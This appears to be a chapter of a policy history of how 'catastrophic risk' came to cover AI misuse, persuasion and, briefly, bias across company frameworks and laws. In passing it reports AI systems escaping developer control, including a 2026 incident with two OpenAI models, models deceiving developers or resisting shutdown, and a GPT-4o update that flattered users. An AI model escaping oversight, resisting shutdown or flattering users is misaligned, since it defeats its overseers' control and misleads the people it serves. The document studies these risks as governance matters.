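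*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by 26 authors, sorted threats into digital, physical and political security, and considered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years. Its conclusion looked further ahead, to highly capable systems that might come to have a "just add your own goals" property, so that someone with little expertise could direct them towards destruction on an unprecedented scale. The report thus linked misuse to existential-risk advocates' older fear of a powerful machine with the wrong goal, since a person could supply that goal on purpose.

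The people who moved the boundary came largely from inside the field, and no rival movement had to force its way in, as campaigners against anti-gay violence had to do with hate-crime law. Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote both documents. Several other co-authors worked at research institutes in Oxford and Cambridge that studied threats to humanity's future. The Future of Life Institute, which later organised the pause letter, paid for some of the work.

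### One heading for attackers and rogue machines

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes a 2022 research agenda by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that widened the meaning of "safety" to include the setting in which people use a system, with AI-assisted cyberattacks as an example.

In June 2023, a month after the one-sentence statement on extinction, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) went much further. It divided the dangers by cause into malicious use (intentional), competition between developers (environmental), failures inside organisations (accidental) and "rogue AIs", meaning systems that escape human control (internal to the technology). It described malicious use as "malicious actors using AIs to cause large-scale devastation", which made scale part of the definition. Biological weapons, which were not among the three security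 domains of 2018, now came first. The category also included propaganda, censorship and surveillance, as well as the deliberate release of uncontrolled AI agents, which combines malice with loss of control.

The argument about biology depends on how many people could create a new pathogen. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the necessary training and access. They argue that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to this number, and that AI assistants could multiply the number many times over. Suppose, for illustration, that each of these people has a one-in-a-million chance of attempting an attack in a given year. Then 30,000 people would produce one attempt about every 33 years, and a hundred times as many people would produce three a year. The reasoning is valid if attackers are held back by a lack of knowledge, but if they lack materials, equipment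 or practical skill instead, a chatbot adds fewer capable people than the multiplication suggests.

Hendrycks and colleagues openly widened the domain. They wrote that work on existential risk had favoured "targeted" remedies, such as research on controlling AI, and that the time had come for "broad" ones. They argued that the dangers make each other worse. For example, a company racing its rivals might neglect security, a thief might then steal its model, and a terrorist might end up using it. Their second reason was that society was "increasingly willing to address various risks from AIs".

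Companies soon turned the idea into policy. In September 2023 Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, published commitments on catastrophic risks, which it defined as "large-scale devastation" that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. It gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples. In its announcement, Anthropic said such risks could come from deliberate misuse by terrorists or states, or from models acting on their own against their designers' intent. OpenAI published a framework for tracking catastrophic risks by category that December.

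### The test that let misuse in

Misuse appears on these lists because it can meet two conditions, both of which are in Anthropic's 2023 definition. The harm must be severe, and advanced AI must make a difference to whether it happens. These conditions apply whether a person or a machine intended the harm, so they can cover both a terrorist using a capable AI assistant and a machine that has escaped control.

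OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) breaks the test into five criteria for the capabilities that the company tracks most closely:

- Someone can describe a plausible causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Evaluators can measure the capability.
- The harm is severe, which OpenAI sets at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.
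- The harm is "net new", so that nobody could have brought it about in the same way with the tools of 2021.
- The harm is immediate, or nobody can feasibly put it right afterwards.

The test excludes a poisoner who gets a chatbot to repeat a library book, because the book would have served as well. It also excludes a stalker who makes fake images with a new model, because the harm falls below the test's threshold for severity, however badly the victim suffers. It includes a novice who gets help that once required a trained specialist and could use it to kill thousands, and a model that carries out an attack of that size by itself.

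Nuclear weapons are as severe a danger as any on the list, yet OpenAI put them in a lower tier, for capabilities it studies but does not yet fully track. In 2026 it explained that much of the relevant knowledge is secret and that anyone building a bomb needs scarce materials, so outsiders cannot study the danger fully. A harm may therefore rank lower because a company cannot measure it, however severe it is.

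California's frontier AI law, which the state enacted in September 2025 as SB 53, is wide on severity and narrow on mechanism. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must have done one of three things:

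- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The legislature's findings attribute catastrophic risks to "both malicious uses and malfunctions". Under the law's definition of catastrophic risk, help with a biological weapon counts no matter how closely a person directs the model, but a cyberattack appears not to count if a hacker supervises the model at each step. A federal bill proposed in July 2026 would close much of this gap. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the Californian threshold but adds cyber weapons to the weapons a model must not help with. The bill went to committee on 23 July, according to BillTrack50's *US HR9925* (2026).

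### From eight billion deaths to fifty

An incident can count as catastrophic under California's threshold with as few as 51 deaths. Extinction would kill about 8.2 billion people, roughly 161 million times as many. The gap is larger still for longtermists, who also count the people who would never be born.

Most of that drop happened before any legislature acted. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 deaths, Anthropic's 2023 threshold was about four million times lower than the death toll of human extinction. The Californian law then lowered the threshold by a further factor of about 40. Its financial threshold is at least 200 times lower than Anthropic's, and because the law counts damage to intangible property, a cyberattack could qualify without hurting anybody.

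In 1995, the religious cult Aum Shinrikyo released a nerve agent on several Tokyo subway trains, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. The deaths alone would not meet California's threshold, but the injuries would exceed it more than a hundredfold. If a frontier model had given the cult expert help, the law would put this attack, from which Tokyo recovered, in the same category as the loss of human control over AI.

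The threshold varied across drafts and states. The California State Assembly's analysis of an earlier draft gives it as more than 100 people. New York's rival law, the RAISE Act, still used 100 deaths when Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) compared the two states. Governor Kathy Hochul then signed a final version in March 2026 that adopted California's figure, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A federal draft from June 2026 would widen the category in another way, by dropping the condition that the harm arise from a single incident, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

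California's law mainly requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. A government can reasonably ask for a report at a much lower level of harm than would justify stopping a technology, so the law's threshold doesn't mean that legislators think 51 deaths are as bad as extinction. The word "catastrophic" becomes confusing when people use it in other settings without giving the threshold.

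Anthropic now objects to the legal usage. A footnote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reserves "catastrophic risk" for the worst harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The company declines to adopt any statutory definition and deals with California's requirements in separate documents. Its usage has narrowed since 2023, when thousands of deaths were enough to qualify. OpenAI keeps two definitions. One is in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet its legal duties, and refers to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The other is in its *Preparedness Framework*, which remains in force.

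### Was it strategy?

One explanation for the change is that including misuse made it easier to persuade people that AI could cause a catastrophe, because terrorists are more familiar than machines with goals of their own. Hendrycks and colleagues open their chapter on malicious use with the Tokyo subway attack and later name ISIS. Almost nobody publicly defends terrorists, so politicians can oppose them as safely as they once sided with Mothers Against Drunk Drivers.

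Misuse also gives existing agencies a role. A 2025 Senate bill that listed weaponisation by foreign adversaries alongside loss of control gave one to the Secretary of Energy, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action in consultation with the director of national intelligence, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026). Wang argues that AI safety works as a "boundary object", a term that lets groups cooperate without agreeing on what it means. American officials who want to limit China's access to advanced chips can therefore describe export controls as a safety measure. In Wang's view, terms like "catastrophic risk" mainly serve particular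 commercial and political interests.

The strongest evidence for this explanation may be that California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. In 2023, Hendrycks and colleagues counted governments among the possible malicious users of AI, because it could help them censor and watch their citizens. The exemption may have a purely legal motive, since a state has limited power to regulate federal agencies. Even so, the definition still covers terrorists but leaves out lawful use by the most powerful potential user.

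The idea that governments matter as buyers is harder to support. Security agencies are attractive customers for AI companies, but none of these documents shows a company choosing its risk categories to win a contract.

The strategic explanation also doesn't easily account for the timing. Terrorists, security agencies and defence budgets cannot explain why the framing changed, because they all existed in 2018, when Brundage and colleagues kept malicious use apart from AI safety and said little about extinction. Defenders of the strategic explanation can answer that the audience changed, since ChatGPT had made politicians far more willing to listen by mid-2023. Hendrycks and colleagues gave this willingness as one of their reasons. That is good evidence that strategy played some part, though people can also choose a convenient moment to say something they believe.

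### Was it learning?

The alternative explanation is that researchers widened the domain because they discovered what AI could do. If so, each change to its boundary should follow new evidence about AI's capabilities.

| Date | Change of boundary | Evidence about capability at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Amodei and colleagues limit their agenda to accidents | Fast progress in image recognition, video games and Go |
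| 2018 | Brundage and colleagues make malicious use a subject of its own | Near-perfect scores on an image-recognition test; realistic synthetic faces |
| June 2023 | Hendrycks and colleagues put malicious use beside rogue AI | A drug-discovery system proposes toxic molecules; chatbots summarise expert knowledge about pathogens |
| April 2025 | OpenAI sets five criteria for tracking a capability | Its tests find no model able to cause severe biological or cyber harm |
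| September 2025 | California sets the threshold at more than 50 people | No published finding that points to this number |
| May–July 2026 | OpenAI adopts the number for legal purposes; a federal bill adds cyber weapons | OpenAI treats some models as past a threshold because it cannot rule this out; two of its models escape in a cyber incident |

New evidence about what AI could do explains fairly well which kinds of misuse entered the catastrophe frame. "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) drew on evidence about images, games and automated hacking, and it covered forged media, drones and cyberattacks. Biology became a leading concern only after researchers showed in 2022 that a system built to find medicines could propose poisons instead.

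But the evidence in 2023 was thin. The drug-discovery system produced candidates on a computer, which is far from making a working weapon, and a chatbot that summarises expert knowledge does not give its user a laboratory or the skill to work in one. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that even without safeguards, its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity, though it wrote that models with such abilities would arrive soon. By then, misuse had been on lists of catastrophic risk for almost two years. In 2023, the case for including it rested on the direction of progress. That can be a good reason to act early, but it is a forecast, of the same general kind as the forecasts about loss of control.

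By May 2026 the position had changed, although the findings were still uncertain. OpenAI said it had treated models as crossing a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This approach reverses the burden of proof roughly as the pause letter's signatories had wanted, but it also means that a model's official risk level partly reflects the limits of the tests. OpenAI warned that some of its tests can clear a model but cannot show that it is dangerous. In a June commentary on a proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) observes that there are no agreed methods for evaluating even cyber, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capability.

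The evidence about cyberattacks is more direct. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed a cyber incident in which two of its models had escaped, and the AI Kill Switch Act followed within days. The FRONTIER Act, with its new clause on cyber weapons, reached Congress on the same day that bill was reported. Its long text was already finished, so the incident cannot have inspired much of it, but members of Congress first read the clause with a recent example in mind.

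Learning what models can do cannot explain where the thresholds were set. A test may show that a model could help a novice, but no test can show that the threshold should be 50 people rather than the 100 in an earlier draft. Legislators chose that number. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, company frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California and New York. The legislators kept the companies' method of listing dangerous capabilities but replaced their figure of thousands of deaths with a far lower one. Evidence about capability therefore best explains which kinds of misuse were included, while politics better explains how severe a case has to be and whose conduct the law exempts.

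### Different remedies, shared capabilities

Two dangers on the same list can require different measures. To stop a terrorist, a company can refuse dangerous requests, check who its customers are and watch for suspicious use. These measures do little against a model that is itself the source of the danger. In that case, the company has to restrict what the model can reach, review the code it writes and look for signs that it deceives people. Anthropic's policy puts weapons and misaligned systems in separate rows, and most of the measures for one differ from those for the other.

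*Against racing to AGI* (2025) extends the objection by treating misuse as a catastrophic risk that remains after alignment succeeds. If AGI gave its owner a decisive advantage over everyone else, a malicious group could use a perfectly obedient system to dominate the world. Obedience would solve the problem of control but make misuse more dangerous, because the system would be a more effective weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues also distinguish misuse from loss of control. They think both social and technical measures can reduce malicious use, whereas controlling AI needs a greater share of technical work.

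People who favour a single list reply that the same capabilities drive both dangers, and cybersecurity is their best example. A model that can break into well-defended computers on a criminal's instructions may also be able to break through its own developer's restrictions. OpenAI's framework applies this reasoning to models that reach its "High" threshold for cyber capability, requiring safeguards against misuse before outside release and against misalignment before large-scale internal use. Politicians have drawn the same connection. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, reports that recent cyber incidents increased concern in Congress about developers losing control of their models.

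The reply is weaker for biology, because a model could help someone make a weapon without tending to escape control. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical capability calls for tighter security and safeguards against misuse, but does not by itself call for safeguards against misalignment. Shared capabilities are a good reason to test for both dangers together, but they do not show that money spent on screening customers will make a model more honest, or that research on honesty will stop a determined user.

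Companies have more settled thresholds for misuse than for loss of control, even though loss of control was the original fear and misuse joined the list later. In September 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) added further protocols for models that might interfere with their operators' ability to direct or shut them down. It had previously called its approach to such risks exploratory. OpenAI still used that word in May 2026 for most of its loss-of-control tiers, but not for its tiers for cyberattacks and weapons.

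## How misinformation entered, left and re-entered lists of severe risk

OpenAI has included biological weapons and cyberattacks in its lists of severe risk since it first published one, but its treatment of misinformation has changed. It began tracking persuasion as a possible source of catastrophe in December 2023, dropped it sixteen months later, and in May 2026 listed a similar risk called "harmful manipulation". Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, while Anthropic's current policy has no threshold for it. The three companies build similar systems and can read the same research, so the differences probably come more from their rules for what to list.

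### From untruth to mass persuasion

The signatories of the March 2023 pause letter asked four questions. The first was whether people should let machines "flood our information channels with propaganda and untruth", and the others were about automating jobs, developing nonhuman minds that might replace us and losing control of civilisation. The *Stochastic Parrots* authors also complained about synthetic text in their reply, so both sides named misinformation as a harm within days of each other. The signatories saw it as an early step towards losing control, while their critics thought it was bad enough by itself.

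The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind the one-sentence statement on extinction, listed misinformation among eight AI risks on its website in 2023, alongside weaponisation and power-seeking. It warned that AI-generated falsehoods could undermine collective decision-making. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a 2022 paper for researchers co-written by the organisation's director, Dan Hendrycks, had called the corresponding risk "eroded epistemics", meaning damage to the ways a society forms and checks its beliefs. The argument about catastrophe therefore predated the use of the more familiar word "misinformation" on the public website.

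Advocates had to explain how misinformation could threaten civilisation, because even a million false articles do not obviously do so. They used two arguments. The first is that whoever controls a persuasive AI that can talk to everybody at once might swing elections or keep hold of power. The second is that a society that cannot agree on basic facts may fail to deal with a pandemic, a war or a dangerous AI system, so misinformation could contribute to a catastrophe without directly killing anyone. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside used both in June 2023. They put "persuasive AIs" under malicious use and worried that chatbots could exploit their users' trust and that people might lose a common understanding of reality.

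The argument about shared knowledge is plausible but hard to limit, since bad schools and partisan television also make a society worse at handling emergencies. Researchers can at least test for persuasion by measuring how far a model changes people's minds, and OpenAI adopted this version of the risk. The definition of catastrophic risk thus grew to include only the part of the misinformation problem that involves attempts to change what people believe or do.

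### Four levels of persuasion

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, dated 18 December 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. The reasoning was economic. Strong persuasion is rare because it takes people a lot of effort, as in a doorstep conversation or a highly polished podcast. A model could produce any content up to its own level of skill for almost nothing. OpenAI therefore graded models by the kind of human persuasion they could make cheap:

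- **Low:** a low-quality article, which is already so common that more of them would make little difference.
- **Medium:** typical human work, such as an opinion piece from a reputable news source or a conversation with a random person. OpenAI compared this to hiring a large, cheap and moderately skilled workforce.
- **High:** a "country-wide change agent", who could dramatically affect elections.
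- **Critical:** content that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI thought this would be a powerful weapon for controlling states and extracting secrets.

OpenAI promised not to release a model still graded above medium once safeguards were in place, and to stop developing one graded above high.

This scale measures persuasiveness regardless of truth, so an honest editorial and a dishonest one get the same grade if they are equally persuasive. OpenAI mentioned disinformation groups in its cybersecurity table, as an example of attackers who buy their tools. It mentioned hallucination, a model's confident invention of falsehoods, only as something it was working on outside the framework. The framework therefore left out much of what people ordinarily call misinformation, even while it listed persuasion as a risk.

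Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected AI to achieve "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", which he said could lead to "very strange outcomes", according to The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks*. In its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI rated that model just inside medium risk for persuasion in text and low risk in every other category. Articles by the model were not more persuasive overall than professional human writing, but they were more persuasive in three cases out of twelve. OpenAI later rated its reasoning model o1 medium risk for persuasion as well.

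### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework on 15 April 2025. It argued explicitly for this domain contraction, as Best expected, but the argument was short. OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" and that many of them needed systemic or societal solutions. It introduced the five criteria in the same version, drawing partly on a framework from Meta, but did not specify which of them persuasion failed to meet.

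OpenAI also did not move persuasion to its research categories, the lower tier where it put nuclear weapons. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigned persuasion to the company's Model Spec (a public document on how its models should behave), to restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying with its products, and to investigations of misuse, including influence operations (coordinated and usually covert campaigns to sway public opinion). The company also cited its work on technical standards for tracing the origin of content and its support for state bills on the subject in Florida and California.

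Severity is the strongest ground for removing misinformation. OpenAI measures severe harm in deaths, grave injuries and economic damage but not political harm, so a manipulated election might be a disaster for a country without causing harm of the kind and scale required. The criterion of immediate or irreparable harm also gives some support for removal, because beliefs usually change slowly and opponents can answer propaganda, although countries rarely rerun elections.

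OpenAI's case is weaker on the other criteria. It had been testing persuasion for over a year, so persuasion was measurable to some degree, although measuring whether an article changes a reader's opinion is very different from measuring a national outcome. The novelty criterion includes scale and cost, and OpenAI had argued in 2023 that models would make strong persuasion nearly free, which sounds like something net new.

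OpenAI also didn't require a direct path to mass harm in every category. It kept AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research) because rapid progress could outpace oversight and have severe consequences that are hard to predict. That danger is indirect, like the danger that a misinformed society will handle emergencies badly.

OpenAI kept parts of the old persuasion category under other names. In 2023 the category had included tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information). In 2025 the company mentioned social engineering under the research category "long-range autonomy" and deception under another research category, "undermining safeguards". It would still look out for a model that fools its developers or tricks an employee during a cyberattack, but it would no longer test, under this framework, how well a model persuades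 the public.

### The critics' replies

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, gathered reactions the day after the change. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that offers tools against AI-manipulated content, called the change a mistake when models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was simply chasing revenue. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at Brookings and two other institutes, objected that OpenAI had ignored context. She wrote that persuasion "may be existentially dangerous to individuals" such as children or people with little understanding of AI. Radsch was extending existential risk to include harm to one person, which a threshold of thousands of deaths excludes by design.

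Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology said it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their systems seemed to be "inching up" on them. GPT-4o's ratings give her some support, since persuasion was the only category in which that model had reached medium. But medium was still one level below the rating that would have blocked release, and OpenAI kept the weapons category even though it had rated o1 medium there too. The ratings are therefore weak evidence that OpenAI dropped persuasion to escape a bad score.

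An AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI, speaking anonymously, defended the decision to Goldman and Kahn, saying that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and less clearly defined than help with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack. He has a point about ambiguity, since public health campaigns and propaganda need the same skill, and researchers at Cornell and MIT found that talking with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories. But biology is ambiguous in the same way, because the knowledge that helps make a vaccine can also help make a weapon, and OpenAI responds by testing for biological capability and adding safeguards.

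Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a societal and regulatory issue. In Gusfield's terms, this would move political responsibility from the developer towards lawmakers. At the time, some members of the European Parliament were complaining that a draft of the EU's code of practice had made tests for disinformation voluntary.

### The return of manipulation

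OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 to explain how it complies with California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers four risks, including harmful manipulation. The final European code names this risk, while California's definition of catastrophic risk has no clause on manipulation, so it more likely returned because of the European rules.

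Manipulation returned to OpenAI's list with less detail than in 2023. OpenAI defines the risk as coming from the "strategic distortion of human behavior" and gives influence operations and election interference as examples. Cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control each have a table of three tiers, and OpenAI estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Manipulation has no table, and OpenAI says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess it. It calls its approach exploratory because of the subject's "nascency as a systemic risk area". That is an odd description of something OpenAI had graded on a four-level scale, with a reason for each level, nearly two and a half years earlier, though it had called those levels speculative.

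OpenAI has a better argument for preferring to monitor models after release. An influence operation needs fake accounts, coordination and an audience. None of these is a property of the model, so a test before release cannot find them, but an investigator looking at a cluster of suspicious accounts sometimes can. But monitoring begins only once a campaign is under way, and a company can watch only its own products. If propagandists download an open-weight model and run it themselves, its developer cannot see what they do with it.

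Manipulation is now on one of OpenAI's lists but not the other. OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing its most serious risks. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, it was still applying the April 2025 version, though it had announced in August that it would revise the framework. The plans it set out then, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), cover monitoring, alignment and security but do not mention persuasion.

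### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind published the first version of its framework in May 2024, according to its *Frontier safety*. Sixteen months later, in version 3.0, it added a critical capability level for harmful manipulation. A critical capability level is the point at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the manipulation level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes settings and severe harm could reasonably result. Google, too, calls the level exploratory. In the same version it introduced lower warning levels for weapons and for models that might undermine human control, but not for manipulation.

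For models at the manipulation level, Google recommends the same protection against theft as for models that could greatly assist cyberattacks or the use of biological weapons. It does not recommend more because manipulation does its harm more slowly and society can defend itself against large-scale misuse, so very burdensome security would not be worth the loss of innovation. These considerations are similar to OpenAI's fifth criterion, which asks whether a harm is immediate or impossible to remedy. But OpenAI uses that criterion to decide whether a danger belongs on its list, while Google uses similar considerations to decide how tightly to guard the model. The two companies could therefore agree on all the facts about manipulation and still disagree about whether to list it as a severe risk.

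They also differ over testing. A Google DeepMind representative told Axios that the company had developed new evaluations with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). In a study described by Google DeepMind (2026), researchers recorded people's attitudes and then randomly assigned them to a comparison group without AI or to one of two AI groups, which differed in whether the model's steering was explicit. Afterwards they measured attitudes again and looked at what participants did as well as what they said. The study separates efficacy, or whether manipulation works, from propensity, or how readily a model attempts it. Persuasion can evidently be tested, at least in a laboratory, though such a study takes longer than an automated test and would be hard to repeat for every model update.

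Anthropic's policy of July 2026 has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings and automated research, but none for mass persuasion. Anthropic leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts, so that this policy can focus on its highest-priority catastrophic risks. Manipulation does come up in the thresholds for misaligned systems and automated research, where a developer would probably need evidence that its models do not tend to deceive or manipulate users. As OpenAI did in 2025, Anthropic kept only the kind of manipulation that could help a model escape human control. Mass persuasion could arguably still meet Anthropic's own definition of catastrophe, by destabilising global systems.

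| Date | Document | Status of the harm | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause letter | First of four questions about AI | Machines could flood information channels with untruth |
| 2023 | Center for AI Safety's list | One of eight risks | It could undermine collective decision-making |
| December 2023 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Tracked, with four levels | Models could make strong persuasion almost free |
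| April 2025 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Removed | It does not fit the five criteria |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Added as a critical capability level | Powerful models could be misused to change beliefs and behaviour |
| May 2026 | OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Listed without tiers | Legal duties; the approach is still exploratory |
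| July 2026 | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | No threshold for mass persuasion | The policy concentrates on the most severe risks |

### What "harmful manipulation" leaves out

The new term covers only the deliberate part of the misinformation problem, in which someone uses a model on a large scale to swing an election or discredit an opponent. This fits easily alongside the threats from terrorists and hackers, which Google also classifies as misuse.

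A model's ordinary mistakes can mislead people without anyone intending to manipulate them. In 2023, for example, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. Such errors may mislead far more people than propagandists do, since they can turn up in any conversation, but each one is small and somebody can usually correct it, so a list of severe risks has some reason to leave them out. It has less reason to leave out the slow accumulation of synthetic text that *Stochastic Parrots* described, if the worry is that people will no longer be able to tell what is true.

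Recommendation systems, which choose the posts or videos each person sees, are missing for a different reason. They can spread falsehoods written by people without generating any text themselves. The companies' frameworks apply to frontier models, so they exclude systems that rank posts, whatever their effect on public debate. In the EU, another law covers these effects. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks they pose to elections and civic discourse.

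In the same month that OpenAI dropped persuasion, it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. It withdrew the update within days and admitted that it had no specific evaluation for this behaviour before release. Such flattery is a harder case because it can change what people believe and do without a malicious user or a model that is trying to escape anyone's control. The 2023 persuasion tests would probably have missed it, because they measured how good a model's arguments were.

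The choice of term also affects who gets the blame. If the problem is called false output, the developer has made a faulty product and ought to fix it. If it is called manipulation, most of the blame falls on whoever runs the campaign, and the developer's role is to police misuse. Gusfield found the same emphasis in research on drunk driving, which focused on the driver more than on the car or the road.

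### Whether the evidence supports inclusion

Several large experiments have established that chatbots can change political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had almost 77,000 participants discuss political issues, 707 in all, with one of 19 language models. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and better prompting made it up to 27 percent more persuasive. Tailoring the message to the individual and using a larger model mattered less. The researchers also checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

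That result again links persuasion to misinformation. A scale like OpenAI's from 2023, which does not account for truth, would show the gain in persuasiveness but not the loss of accuracy. The result also complicates testing before release, because much of a model's persuasive power may come from what someone does to it afterwards.

About two months before the 2024 US presidential election, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,000 Americans talk with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, 2025). The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect earlier studies had found for political advertisements. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments before elections in Canada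 and Poland, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved by around 10 points.

These participants had agreed to a political conversation with a machine, which most voters would never seek out. Chen, Kalla and colleagues tried to account for this in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (2025). They combined two survey experiments with a simulation of the cost of reaching people, and estimated that a chatbot campaign would spend $48 to $74 for each voter it persuaded, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Even the lower figure is far from the almost free persuasion that OpenAI had in mind in 2023. They also concluded that traditional campaigning was still much easier to scale up.

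A small effect can still decide a close election. If a chatbot campaign reaches one percent of voters and makes one in twenty of them switch sides, it changes one vote in 2,000 and shifts the margin between two candidates by a tenth of a percentage point. Most elections are not that close, but the US presidential election of 2000 was decided by 537 votes out of nearly six million in Florida, a margin about ten times smaller than that shift.

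Evidence from actual influence operations is scarcer. In *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Wack and colleagues examined a website with ties to Russia that had begun using AI to produce its articles. After the change, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found them about as persuasive as the old ones. This increase in output without a loss of persuasiveness roughly matches OpenAI's medium level. The study does not show how many people changed their minds, which a claim of severe harm would need to establish.

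All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may be more persuasive. The results fit OpenAI's old medium level fairly well, and nothing in them yet resembles a country-wide change agent. They are a good reason to keep measuring persuasion and weaken the argument that nobody can measure it before release. They do not show that AI persuasion could cause severe harm as OpenAI defined it in 2025, so the company had a defensible reason to leave it out. The case for including persuasion depends on whether damage to an election counts as severe even when nobody dies, a question that experiments on persuasion cannot resolve.

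## How bias and discrimination were left outside

Bias is a system's tendency to treat some groups of people worse than others, and discrimination is the treatment that results. AI ethics scholars have documented both for years. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have frameworks that set thresholds for severe risk, but none for bias or discrimination. Some governments did include both on official lists of AI risks. Then, between February and July 2025, officials in London, Brussels and Washington each moved bias out of the group of harms that get the most scrutiny. They gave different reasons and moved it to different positions.

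### Four versions of the European code

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations is in this category. A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can meet these requirements and gives those that sign it one way to show that they comply. Independent experts wrote the code in several rounds, with comments from around 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

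Accounts differ on whether discrimination became optional in the second draft or the third. The drafts themselves show that it was the third.

The European Commission published the first draft on 14 November 2024. It required signatories to treat six dangers as systemic risks: cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale illegal discrimination. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, wanted the discrimination entry to be broader. In its comments on the draft, CDT (2024) called "large-scale" unnecessary and pointed to evidence of serious and possibly intractable bias in current models.

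The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which followed on 19 December, kept discrimination on a mandatory list of five risks. Its examples were models used in high-stakes decision systems, where they could discriminate against large numbers of people, and models that pass discriminatory patterns on to the many products built on them. The entry excluded intentional misuse and covered only discrimination that arises from a model's own tendencies.

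The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published on 11 March 2025, cut the mandatory list of risks to four: cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It included non-discrimination as an example on a separate list of risks "for potential consideration". A company had to address a risk from that second list only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable to the company and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. The final code of July 2025 kept the same four mandatory risks.

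| Version | Mandatory risks | Discrimination | Other fundamental rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, 14 November 2024 | Six | Mandatory | Companies may add further risks, such as large-scale privacy infringements |
| Second draft, 19 December 2024 | Five | Mandatory, with examples | Companies must consider them when looking for additional risks |
| Third draft, 11 March 2025 | Four | Optional | Optional |
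| Final code, July 2025 | Four | An example to draw on when listing possible risks | One of five types of risk to search |

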